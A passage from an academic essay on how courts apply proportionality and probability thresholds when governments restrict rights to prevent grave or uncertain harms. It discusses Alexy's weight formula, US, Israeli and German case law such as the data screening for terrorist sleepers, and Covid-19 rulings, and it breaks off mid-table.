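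At the balancing stage, judges need to estimate how much harm the measure will avert by comparing what would happen with and without it. The total size of the danger can mislead them. If a disaster would kill a million people and a ban would make it only slightly less likely, judges should weigh the small reduction in expected deaths, not the full million. *R v K.R.J.* (2016) concerned new Canadian restrictions on contact with children, which were applied to sex offenders who had committed their crimes before the law existed. The aim was very serious, but the government lost because it had little evidence of how much extra protection came from applying the restrictions to these offenders.

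Courts disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Canadian judges require scientific evidence if it is available. If it is inconclusive, or nobody could produce it, they may accept a "reasonable apprehension of harm" based on reason and logic. The United States Supreme Court was much stricter in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The majority held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

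### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy gives the most precise account of how to combine the size of a danger with the quality of the evidence. He developed it in reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had objected that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force, as Alexy reports in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*.

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from what he calls the *law of balancing*, under which the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Judges grade each side as light, moderate or serious. To grade the importance of the aim, they ask how much state inaction would harm it, so they compare an actual interference with a hypothetical one.

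A case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* shows how this grading works. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a German court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born murderer" did moderate harm at most, because the magazine made similar jokes about many people and had called the federal president a "born citizen". Damages for that phrase were therefore disproportionate. But calling a severely disabled man a cripple was humiliating and did him serious harm. Because that harm was as serious as the interference with free expression, the court let that part of the award stand.

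Alexy's full formula adds two further factors to intensity. With 1 standing for the restricted right and 2 for the competing aim, it reads:

**C = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)**

- C is the concrete weight of the right, meaning its weight in this case relative to the aim.
- I is the intensity of the interference: 1 if light, 2 if moderate, 4 if serious.
- A is the abstract weight of the right or aim, apart from the facts of the case, on the same scale. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
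- R is the reliability of the factual premises: 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if plausible, 1/4 if merely not evidently false.

If C is greater than 1, the restriction is disproportionate. If C is less than 1, the restriction is justified. If C is exactly 1, the legislature may choose, so a court lets the restriction stand. Borowski points out in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that this last rule gives the government the benefit of the doubt, and that the structure of balancing does not require it.

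The intensities double at each step because Alexy believes that interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it deepens. The reliabilities reflect his second rule, the *epistemic law of balancing*, which requires more certain premises for a heavier interference. This rule follows from the formula. If the abstract weights are equal and the interference is certain, a restriction passes only if R₂ is at least I₁ ÷ I₂. Against a serious danger, a light restriction therefore needs a reliability of at least 1/4, a moderate one at least 1/2, and a serious one 1.

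Suppose a government closes a whole field of research because a few scientists fear it could cause a disaster. The researchers are certain to lose their freedom to work, and the loss is serious, so their side scores 4 × 1 = 4. The danger is equally serious, but the evidence for it is thin, so it scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The ratio is 4 and the ban fails. If the government only required the researchers to register their experiments, the interference would be light and score 1 × 1 = 1. The two sides would tie, and the requirement would stand. The table gives the ratio for every combination, assuming a serious danger, equal abstract weights and an interference that is certain.

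| Interference with the right | Reliable evidence of danger | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal abstract weights. If the judges gave life an abstract weight of 4 and freedom of research a weight of 1, the danger would score 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, and even the complete ban would tie. A government with weak evidence therefore has good reason to argue about abstract weights, and the formula provides no way to settle that argument.

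Alexy also uses the formula to work backwards from a judgment. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's prohibition of cannabis, although it found the legislature's factual assumptions no better than "maintainable", which counts as 1/2. Public health could score at most 4, so its weight was at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the interference with liberty as moderate at worst. The inference is valid if the court was consistent, but someone who thinks a criminal prohibition is a serious interference could equally conclude that the court was wrong.

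The formula grades the reliability of a premise but has no separate place for the probability of harm. Engineers may know with great confidence that a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander. The premise is then completely reliable but the danger is small, so a judge would have to reflect the low chance by grading the danger as less than serious. If a disaster is unprecedented, nobody may know how likely it is, and the judge can only give a lower reliability grade to the claim that it could happen at all.

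### Why extinction scores no more than 4

Alexy's scale stops at "serious". An industrial accident that would kill several hundred people scores 4, and so does the extinction of humanity.

An *expected value* calculation, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, has no such cap. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, more than in most disasters that governments routinely prepare for. If the government also counts everyone who would otherwise be born, the total can become large enough to outweigh any liberty, however small the probability.

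The cap looks like a mistake if a state should go further to save everyone than to save a few hundred people. Extinction is also irreversible and would end every right, including the one the government wants to restrict, while a researcher can usually return to work after a ban. Alexy's own reasoning seems to count against the cap, because he makes the numbers grow faster as harms become worse but stops where the differences are greatest. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide on lockdowns with only plausible evidence of how the virus spread. With equal abstract weights, a serious restriction would therefore have failed by 2 to 1.

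One argument for the cap is that judges can give reasons for calling a harm serious, and the parties can dispute those reasons, but nobody can do this for the claim that one harm is nine million times as bad as another. An uncapped scale would also give an advantage to whichever government described the largest catastrophe. Its opponents could respond with speculation of their own, because a sweeping power to prevent extinction has some small chance of helping to create a permanent tyranny. If judges had to multiply that chance by an enormous harm too, speculation would decide the case. The cap limits both sides equally, because a permanent tyranny would also score 4.

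As the left-hand column of the table shows, reliable evidence of a serious danger is always enough to justify restricting a single right of equal abstract weight, because the worst result is a tie. In such cases the cap matters only when the evidence is weak, so the dispute is only over whether the size of a disaster can make up for missing evidence.

The cap causes more trouble when a measure restricts several rights at once. Borowski explains that the formula then adds up the weights on each side. A general lockdown that seriously restricted both movement and family life would score 8, while a single serious danger could score at most 4, even on perfect evidence. The government could add interests to its side, such as public health and national security, but the result would then depend on how many separate interests its lawyers listed for the same disaster.

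Alexy allows more grades as long as people can still understand them, so judges could make a modest repair by adding a fourth, worth 8, for irreversible destruction on a national or global scale. Thin evidence of such a danger would then support a moderate restriction, and plausible evidence would support a serious one. This seems better than either alternative because the size of the disaster would strengthen the government's case, but the government could not close a field of research over a fear that was merely not evidently false.

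### Incommensurable values

Critics of proportionality object that balancing requires a common unit, which free expression and privacy, for example, do not have. The legal philosopher Grégoire Webber argues that two laws can be ranked rationally only if one is at least as good as the other in every respect, and that otherwise the legislature simply has to choose.

Möller replies that if reason could never rank such options, a legislature could never be wrong to prefer one to another, and judges would have nothing to review. He also denies that balancing must mean cost-benefit analysis. In *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people who lived near Heathrow airport complained about night flights. A purely monetary comparison would have easily favoured the airlines, yet the European Court of Human Rights first ruled for the residents and then, on a rehearing, for the government. Möller thinks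 the judges were reasoning about how much noise a country may fairly impose on some people for the benefit of the rest.

Alexy answers that judges need only compare how important two things are under the constitution, not the things themselves. His example is life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street. Liberty and clean streets have no common unit, but the punishment is clearly excessive. The example shows that such comparisons are sometimes possible. It helps less in close cases, and a serious restriction that might prevent an unprecedented disaster is likely to be one.

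The legal scholar Francisco Urbina, in *A Critique of Proportionality* (2012), presents defenders of the test with a dilemma. If judges are supposed to maximise the satisfaction of rights and interests, they need a common measure for comparing them, and none exists. If balancing just means moral reasoning about everything relevant, as Möller says, the test leaves judges free to reach almost any conclusion. Mattias Kumm's defence of proportionality suggests a reply to the second half of the dilemma. In his view, the main value of judicial review is that it forces a government to justify itself in public to the person it restricts, and questioning can expose a bad justification even if the judges have no formula for the right answer.

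### Erosion of rights and false precision

Tsakyrakis makes the best-known case that proportionality weakens rights. In his essay *Total Freedom*, he argues that the test treats rights as equal to every other interest, so judges ask whether a measure is excessive when they should ask whether it is wrong. One decision he criticizes is *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights allowed the Austrian authorities to suppress a film that offended Catholics. He thinks the Court should have given the Catholic majority's offence no weight.

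Möller agrees that the case was probably wrongly decided but blames the judges, because they could have rejected Austria's aim as illegitimate at the first stage. Kumm would also exclude some reasons before any weighing begins, such as the wish to impose one view of the good life. He and Alec Walen also argue that human dignity can give a person an almost absolute right not to be used as a means to other people's ends. For example, a state may not kill one person to provide organs for five. The German judges applied a similar idea when they refused to weigh the lives of passengers on a hijacked airliner against the lives of people on the ground.

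These replies show that the test can protect rights strongly if judges want it to. Ponomarenko quotes András Sajó and Renáta Uitz, who warn that German judges favoured rights because of the country's commitment to them after Nazi rule, and that without such a commitment, balancing easily goes against rights. This is a serious concern in emergencies, when judges are frightened too.

Tsakyrakis also argues, as his other main charge in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), that the test is a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". Alexy replies that each number in his formula stands for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", which the judge must defend with ordinary legal and moral arguments. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister defend the formula similarly in *The Constitutional Structure of Proportionality* (2012), arguing that it shows which judgments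 a court has to make and how they fit together, while moral argument supplies their content.

This is a fair description of what Alexy intended, but the choice of scale can change the result. He also offers a nine-step scale whose values double from 1 to 256. On that scale, the research ban might count as the mildest kind of serious interference, at 64, and extinction as the gravest kind of harm, at 256. With the weakest evidence, extinction would score 256 × 1/4 = 64, so the ban that failed by 4 to 1 would tie. Part of this change is an improvement, because the finer scale reflects a real difference between the two harms. The rest comes from leaving reliability on three steps. If reliability also had nine steps, halving each time, the weakest evidence would reduce 256 to 1 and the ban would fail by 64 to 1.

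Courts can apply proportionality without calculating in this way. Petersen argues that Alexy's theory misdescribes how even the German court applies the test, so objections to the formula do not refute other versions of proportionality. In Canada, the final balance has almost never decided a case. The Department of Justice Canada identifies *K.R.J.* as the only Supreme Court case in which a measure passed every earlier stage but failed the last. However, Canadian judges do some of their weighing under minimal impairment, so the critics' objections apply there too.

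## How probable a feared harm must be

A government that restricts rights to prevent a disaster is acting on a forecast, so a court reviewing the restriction needs some rule about how likely the disaster must be. The proportionality test, even in Alexy's version, does not provide one. American, Israeli and German courts have tried to set one and have reached different answers.

### Three designs

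The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The government must show that the harm is, say, more likely than not, however grave it is. Under a sliding scale, the graver the harm, the less probable it has to be. The third rule is a sliding scale with a minimum probability that the government must show even for the gravest harms.

Suppose a restriction would remove a danger completely, and judges consider it justified if it prevents at least ten expected deaths. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both equal ten expected deaths, so the restriction would be justified in either case.

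| Danger | Expected deaths | Fixed threshold of 50% | Sliding scale | Sliding scale with a floor of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 5 deaths | 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | 10 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths | 10 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A pure sliding scale treats the last two dangers alike, while a probability floor rules out restrictions based on the third. A fixed threshold permits restrictions to prevent the smallest danger but not the two larger ones, although judges who use one may still weigh the harm afterwards. Courts state their thresholds in words such as "likely" or "near certainty", so nobody can say exactly where they would draw these lines.

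### From "clear and present danger" to *Brandenburg*

In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the defendants had distributed leaflets urging men of draft age to resist conscription. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether their words created a "clear and present danger" of harms that Congress had a right to prevent. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions despite this seemingly demanding test. *Probability Thresholds as Deontological Constraints in Global Constitutionalism* (Cohen-Eliya and Stopler, 2011) mentions a similar requirement in an earlier Prussian case, in which the police had to show "an actual, near, impending danger" before they could censor a play.

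The Supreme Court turned the test into a sliding scale in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's leading opinion borrowed a formula from Judge Learned Hand's decision in the appeal court, which said courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech. Hand had proposed a similar calculation for accidents in 1947, under which someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

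In *Dennis*, the discount for improbability made little difference. Vinson reasoned that an attempt to overthrow the government was a sufficient evil even if it was "doomed from the outset", and that the damage such attempts cause made it impossible to judge the law by their chance of success. The Court upheld the convictions. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, found no evidence that teaching Soviet theory had created a clear and present danger.

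In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a racist speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting or producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. Neither condition becomes easier to meet when the feared harm is worse. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a much broader meaning of "imminent" for derogation, which covered an attack that could come at any time.

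The Supreme Court did not explain why it had moved away from discounting. It never overruled *Dennis*, and in *Brandenburg* it treated that case as consistent with the new rule. The Court most likely moved away from the formula because it had worked badly. If the evil is the destruction of the government, almost any probability is enough, so the formula gave least protection to the people whom officials feared most. Speakers also could not know in advance whether they were committing a crime, because that depended on a judge's later estimate of how likely a remote event was.

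The Court still used the formula in 1976, when it reviewed an order restricting press coverage before a murder trial and struck the order down. *Brandenburg* covers only advocacy, so it does not settle how likely a disaster must be before a state may restrict dangerous conduct. For other fundamental rights, American judges mostly apply strict scrutiny, which has no agreed place for probability. Cohen-Eliya and Stopler report that scholars have suggested considering probability either when judges ask how compelling the government's interest is or when they ask whether the law is narrowly tailored. The courts have not explicitly adopted either suggestion.

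### Israel's categorical tests

In 1953, Israel's interior minister suspended a newspaper over an article attacking the government. The law allowed this if a publication was "likely to endanger the public peace", and he argued that even a small likelihood was enough. Although Israel had no constitutional bill of rights at the time, the Supreme Court held in *Kol Ha'am* that he had to show a near certainty of harm.

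The court later set other thresholds for other conflicts. A reasonable likelihood of harm was enough to restrict speech that might prejudice a trial, or to bar a candidate from an election in order to protect Israel's existence as a Jewish and democratic state. The court also began to consider how severe the harm would be. To restrict speech for national security, the government had to show a near certainty of severe harm, and to protect religious feelings, it had to show a near certainty of "severe, grave and serious" injury to them.

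Cohen-Eliya and Stopler want courts everywhere to adopt thresholds like these. Judges would apply them after the necessity stage and before balancing, and would consider the size of the harm only when balancing. The threshold is meant to give rights priority, since a government that failed to meet it would lose without any balancing. But the thresholds are only partly fixed. Judges would choose among a few widely spaced levels by comparing the importance of the right with that of the state's interest, and Cohen-Eliya and Stopler approve of a lower threshold when the state's existence is at stake. Even the lowest level, a reasonable likelihood, would bar restrictions based on a one-in-a-million danger.

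Israeli courts relied less on thresholds after 1992, when new Basic Laws on human rights led them to adopt proportionality. In 2008 an organisation of terrorism victims asked to place 51 protesters outside the Jerusalem hotel where President George W. Bush was staying and outside the prime minister's home. The police refused and offered no evidence that the protest would endanger anyone. The judges upheld the refusal by balancing, without first applying a threshold, although the police would probably have lost under *Kol Ha'am*.

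Any probability threshold depends on whether the risk is measured for a whole group or for each person in it, as a 2006 Israeli ruling on family reunification shows. After a series of attacks by terrorists from the occupied territories, parliament had barred Palestinians living there from joining spouses in Israel. The government presented evidence that 26 of the 130,000 Palestinians who had entered through family reunification were suspected of involvement in terrorism. Justice Asher Grunis, who voted to uphold the ban, considered it certain that admitting thousands more would lead to harm to human life. Cohen-Eliya and Stopler reply that the probability for each applicant was minuscule.

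At the past rate, the chance that any one applicant would come under suspicion was 1 in 5,000, while the chance that at least one of 20,000 new applicants would do so was about 98 per cent. Both calculations are defensible, so a threshold means little until judges decide whether it applies to each applicant or to the whole group. The individual figure seems fairer where the state can examine people one by one, as the dissenting judges wanted. It is less useful for a hazard such as a leak from one of several thousand laboratories, when nobody can tell beforehand which one is dangerous.

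### The German search for sleepers

Some of the men who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany. The police therefore looked for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until someone calls on them to act. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), police forces across the country obtained records from universities, residents' registration offices and the register of foreigners. They filtered these for men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, current or former students, and from a list of mainly Muslim countries.

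North Rhine-Westphalia alone collected about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched. The national database of possible sleepers received almost 32,000 entries. Officers compared these with other lists, including those of people who held pilot's licences or needed security clearance under the nuclear energy law, but found no sleepers.

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the court order authorising the search. The state's police law required a "present danger", which traditionally means that the damage has begun or will almost certainly follow at once or very soon. The lower courts nevertheless approved the search, in effect using a pure sliding scale. Kett-Straub summarises their rule of thumb in *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional*: the more serious the expected damage, the less probable it needs to be.

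The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the student by six votes to two. The majority accepted the sliding scale in principle. A legislature may require a lower probability of harm, and less certainty about the underlying facts, when the harm is graver or the interference with rights is lighter. But the judges held that "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", even for exceptionally weighty interests. A search this intrusive required at least a *specific danger*, meaning that harm was sufficiently likely in the individual case and in the foreseeable future. The police needed facts to support that forecast, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack, and a general threat of terrorism was not enough.

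The majority also had a reason that did not depend on how likely the harm was. The police could collect whatever data was "necessary", and a judge can decide what that includes when the danger is specific. If officers have evidence of a plot against an airport, for example, a judge can ask whether they need the records of medical students. But almost any record might help against terrorism in general, so the necessity requirement would no longer limit what the police can collect.

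The constitution set a lower threshold than the state's own law. The judges did not think it required a present danger, because screening takes so long that it would usually come too late if the state had to wait for one. They also accepted a *permanent danger*, one that could materialise at any time over a long period, as long as the government had specific facts showing it existed.

Justice Evelyn Haas dissented and defended the lower courts' rule. She argued that people cannot use their freedom without security, and that the possible deaths of many innocent people justified acting on a lower probability. She also considered the interference minor, since public bodies already held the data and officers had looked individually at fewer than a hundred people in this case. Her second argument is stronger, because under the majority's own scale a lighter interference requires a lower probability.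 But the majority had good reasons to call the interference serious. The search covered millions of people who had given no cause for suspicion, used their religion as a criterion, and risked stigmatising Muslims.

Haas complained that the ruling left the state largely defenceless. Kett-Straub replies that data screening had never been much of a defence. Its one relevant success came in the late 1970s, against the Red Army Faction, a far-left group whose members paid for electricity in cash under false names. The police took the list of cash customers, removed everyone who appeared in official registers, and found one flat and one terrorist. Sleepers had no such giveaway because they behaved like everyone else. The failure of the search suggests that it would have prevented little harm even if the danger was real, though it does not prove that Germany had no sleepers.

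### Whether the German floor has moved

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power that allowed North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency to search computers secretly over the internet (*Provisions of the North Rhine-Westphalia Constitution Protection Act regarding remote searches*, 2008). The court held that the state may infiltrate a computer only if there are factual indications of a specific danger to an exceptionally significant interest (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008*, 2008).

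Those interests include life, liberty, and public goods whose loss would threaten the state or the basis of human existence. The judges repeated that harm must be sufficiently probable even when the weightiest of these interests are at stake. On this reasoning, a government that fears the end of humanity must still show that the danger meets the minimum probability. If a statute sets that minimum too low, requiring a judge to approve each search does not fix the problem, because the judge can only check whether the statute's conditions are met.

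The 2008 judgment also loosened the requirement somewhat. Officials did not have to show that the danger would probably arise in the near future, provided that facts already pointed to particular people and to an event whose nature and timing they could roughly foresee. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this into a separate standard, a "sufficiently identifiable danger", which is now the minimum for intrusive secret surveillance. *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) applied it to the secret surveillance of terrorism suspects' contacts. Vague indications are still not enough, but in terrorism cases the police may not need to know what kind of attack to expect or when, if a person's own conduct makes one specifically probable. The court's example is someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp.

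| Level of danger | What the facts must show | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Present danger | Harm has begun or is about to follow | More than the constitution requires for data screening |
| Specific danger | Harm is sufficiently likely in this case and in the foreseeable future | Screening the data of people under no suspicion |
| Identifiable danger | Particular people or events point to a specific danger that may develop | Intrusive secret surveillance of those people |
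| General threat | Attacks are possible | Neither of these |

Later decisions have kept this minimum. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 14 November 2024* (2024), it applies to particularly intrusive covert surveillance. The case concerned long-term observation with photography or video. In June 2025 the court upheld a power to intercept messages, if necessary by hacking a phone. Kemper (2026) explains in *Trojaner I* that the police could use this power below the level of a specific danger, but only to prevent terrorist offences that were specifically probable. The judges restated that the less probability a law requires, the more important the interest it protects must be.

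The minimum probability of harm required is therefore lower than it was in 2006, but only for surveillance of particular people. These decisions do not undermine the ruling on sleepers, because the newer standard requires a particular target and mass screening has none.

Foreign intelligence is an exception. In its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted in principle that the Federal Intelligence Service may search international communications for signs of cyberattacks without any specific grounds. The court reasoned that early warning of foreign threats had become exceptionally important and that a cyberattack on key infrastructure could be as serious as an armed attack. But it accepted this power only for an agency that gathers intelligence and has no police powers of its own, and considered the same power disproportionate for domestic authorities.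 The court still found the law defective, partly because the law did not properly require the service to filter out purely domestic messages.

### The case for a floor

Like the cap on Alexy's scale, a minimum probability stops a government from compensating for weak evidence by describing a larger disaster. If the required probability simply fell in proportion to the size of the harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths justified a restriction, so would a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a billion deaths. Anyone can invent a danger that unlikely, and it is almost impossible to disprove.

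Small errors in estimating a probability also matter more when the probability is low. Cohen-Eliya and Stopler borrow an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Masur, in which a government estimates a risk at 2 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000. That error doubles its estimate of the expected harm. In the earlier comparison, an error of one in a million would raise the expected deaths in the catastrophic case from 10 to 20, but in the 1% case only from 10 to 10.001. No court can estimate probabilities precisely enough to make the catastrophic calculation reliable.

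There is some evidence that when an outcome frightens people, they respond to the outcome and ignore its probability. Psychologists call this *probability neglect*. In one study, people reacted similarly to nuclear waste whether the probability of harm was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. *Dennis* suggests that judges who hear expert evidence can make the same mistake, though such studies do not show this. The temptation to ignore the odds is greater when the restriction falls on a minority, as in the Israeli family case, because most voters are then reassured without being restricted themselves.

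### The case against a floor

Setting a minimum probability for restricting rights can leave people exposed to a large combined risk, even if each hazard alone is too unlikely to justify a restriction. Suppose there are a thousand unrelated hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 would rule out restrictions against every one of them, although together they have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and an expected toll of 10,000 deaths.

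The result also depends on the period that judges choose. A disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any given year has about a 1% chance of happening within a century, so its probability can be below the minimum over one year but well above the same minimum over a hundred. The German phrase "foreseeable future" doesn't settle which period to use, and a government will prefer the longer one.

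The objection is strongest when the evidence is good. Engineers may have enough records of component failures to know that a dam has a tiny chance of collapsing. Two of the main reasons for a floor, that threats may be invented and estimates may be inaccurate, then carry little weight. Governments already regulate small risks like this through building and safety rules, which few people consider oppressive. Cohen-Eliya and Stopler accept such regulation where it does not harm constitutional rights, but they would keep the highest thresholds for the most fundamental rights.

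The best design is probably a minimum probability that rises with the severity of the restriction. Detention, mass surveillance or a ban on publishing would need facts pointing to a specific danger, while an inspection or a duty to report accidents could be justified with much less. The 2006 order leaves room for this, since the majority suggested that the legislature might have been allowed to set a lower threshold if the screening had caused no notable harm to the people it covered. Some rare disasters would still happen, because light measures cannot prevent all of them. That is a real drawback, but a pure sliding scale would let governments impose the harshest measures on the basis of very weak forecasts.

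### When nobody knows the probability

A danger with an estimated probability of one in a million differs from one whose probability is unknown, though lawyers often call both remote. Data on a well-studied machine can justify such an estimate, but for some dangers no record or accepted theory supports any estimate. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called the first kind *risk* and the second *uncertainty*. The danger from sleepers was a case of uncertainty, because the police could not count people who by definition did nothing unusual.

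A harm whose probability is unknown may still be likely. Suppose some experts put the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people at 1 in 10, others put it at 1 in a billion, and nobody can show who is right. The expected number of deaths then ranges from 0.01 to 1 million. A judge who used a pure sliding scale would have to pick a probability, and the outcome of the case would depend on that choice. Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the average depends mostly on the highest one.

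If a harm must reach a minimum probability, the government loses in both situations, but for different reasons. In the first, good evidence shows that the danger is too improbable. In the second, the danger may be far more probable than the minimum, and the government loses only because it has the burden of proof. The majority in the sleepers case distinguished how probable the harm must be from how certain the facts behind the forecast must be.

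The difference between a low probability and an unknown one affects what a government can usefully do next. More research into a danger that really is one in a million will only confirm that it is below the required probability. When the probability is unknown, research could show that it is above or below that level, so a court has more reason to accept a light, temporary measure that produces evidence, such as a duty to report near-accidents, while it still refuses a ban.

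## Restricting rights when the science is uncertain

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments restricted travel, worship and protest before scientists knew exactly how the virus spread or which restrictions would slow it. When people challenged these measures, judges had to apply the proportionality test without many of the facts it depends on. They disagreed about how much this uncertainty should count in the government's favour.

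### A closed border and a night curfew

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador declared a public health emergency on 18 March 2020. Its Chief Medical Officer of Health authorised travel restrictions on 29 April, according to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). Non-residents could enter only in exceptional circumstances and with advance approval. In May, officials refused entry to Kimberley Taylor of Nova Scotia, whose mother had died suddenly and whose family was in the province. They let her in ten days later, but she and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked the courts to declare that the ban had violated her rights.

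The evidence at trial was limited. The court heard an estimate that the disease was about ten times as deadly as influenza. Taylor argued that self-isolation, testing, contact tracing and a narrower ban on high-risk travellers would have a similar effect. The province feared that some travellers, though probably only a few, would not isolate properly. Labelle Eastaugh explains in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* that even a few mattered because the province had a realistic chance of suppressing the virus almost completely for a time, as long as new outbreaks stayed rare.

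All nine Supreme Court of Canada judges in *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026) found the province's travel ban justified, although they disagreed about which part of the Charter it had infringed. According to *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), a summary by the law firm BLG, the majority called the ban "carefully tailored" and warned several times against judging a crisis with hindsight. In *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits*, Adjara (2026) asks whether quarantine, testing or compassionate entry could have worked instead. Compassionate entry is the hardest alternative for the province to dismiss, because the ban already allowed exceptions and one more bereaved relative in quarantine would have added little risk.

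Germany's "emergency brake" dates from April 2021, when scientists knew much more. If a district's weekly count of new infections rose above 100 per 100,000 residents, contact limits and a 10 p.m. curfew took effect there two days later (Morrison Foerster, *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’*). The law was due to expire at the end of June. Researchers broadly agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections, but the evidence on how much a curfew added was mixed. Lawmakers wanted the curfew mainly to discourage evening gatherings in private homes, where the police could not easily enforce the contact limits.

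In *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew while the case continued, but left open whether it was constitutional. The court upheld the curfew that November in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), but held that measures against a pandemic must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect". The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that supported one of the complaints, points out that the judges stressed lawmakers' wide latitude at almost every step, but still set strict requirements for curfews.

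The Canadian and German courts both kept their normal test, then made it easier to pass by accepting a reasonable reading of incomplete evidence.

### Restrictions that failed

In July 2020, the highest administrative court in the German state of Baden-Württemberg ruled that testing every slaughterhouse worker twice a week was disproportionate, because officials could have exempted workers who had little contact with colleagues, or tested only people at particular risk, such as those returning from holiday. In September, Bavaria's highest administrative court ruled against a ban on parties and barbecues in public places because it covered even small gatherings. The judges thought the danger came from large crowds whose members officials could not trace afterwards, rather than from barbecuing itself.

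Ondřejek and Horák (2024), in *Proportionality during Times of Crisis*, consider such rulings too strict, because the judges knew that the measures restricted liberty but could not know whether milder alternatives would protect people equally well. This criticism fits the slaughterhouse case better than the barbecue case. German meat plants had just had large outbreaks, and officials could not easily predict which workers would infect others. In the barbecue case, a cap on numbers would have dealt with the danger the Bavarian judges identified, and they could see this without precise knowledge of the virus.

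In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, that a Swiss ban on demonstrations during the Covid-19 pandemic had violated freedom of assembly. A Geneva trade union association had brought the case. The ban had lasted a long time, allowed no exceptions and carried criminal penalties, and no Swiss court had reviewed it promptly. While it was in force, employees could still work side by side in offices and factories. The majority acknowledged that governments had known little about the virus and had to act quickly, but gave this little weight.

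The chamber's judgment is no longer good law. In November 2023 the Court's Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible because the association had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland. The Court has therefore not finally decided whether the ban was lawful, though the chamber's comparison between demonstrations and factories is still useful for examining restrictions.

### Who loses when nobody knows

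In an ordinary proportionality test, courts resolve doubt in favour of liberty, a rule known as *in dubio pro libertate*. If the evidence at any stage of the test is inconclusive, the government loses. This works well when the government could have obtained better evidence before acting. At the start of an epidemic nobody has that evidence, so a court that applied the rule strictly would strike down nearly every serious measure.

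Courts could reverse the burden of proof and require claimants to prove that a restriction is disproportionate. But claimants would then have to produce the same missing evidence, usually with far less money and without the government's data. Friedman and Sangiuliano reject this solution in *Proportionality and precaution* (2025) because it would make many laws almost impossible to challenge.

Canadian courts instead keep the burden of proof on the government but require it to show only a reasonable apprehension of harm. Friedman and Sangiuliano argue that judges apply this standard inconsistently. In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed as speculative the fear that inaccurate opinion polls would mislead voters just before an election. In *Bryan* (2007), it accepted that reporting early results from one part of the country while another was still voting could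 damage confidence in the election. Neither harm was easy to prove, and it is unclear why the Court accepted only the second.

A better rule would let a government benefit from uncertainty only after showing that the uncertainty is genuine. The German court came close to this in its 1994 cannabis case. It examined and updated the medical research the legislature had used, then deferred to the legislature only on questions that remained unresolved. Under this approach, a government that could have run an inexpensive study but did not would still lose the case.

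### A precautionary version of the test

Ondřejek and Horák would keep every stage of the proportionality test, but in an emergency they would count doubt in favour of a measure instead of against it. They define an emergency, declared or not, as a situation in which the facts are much less certain and the possible harm much more serious than normal. Judges would then strike down a measure only if it *manifestly* failed a stage, meaning the available evidence made failure very likely.

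| Stage | Ordinary test: the government must show that | Precautionary test: the measure fails only if it is very likely that |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | the measure advances its aim | it cannot contribute at all |
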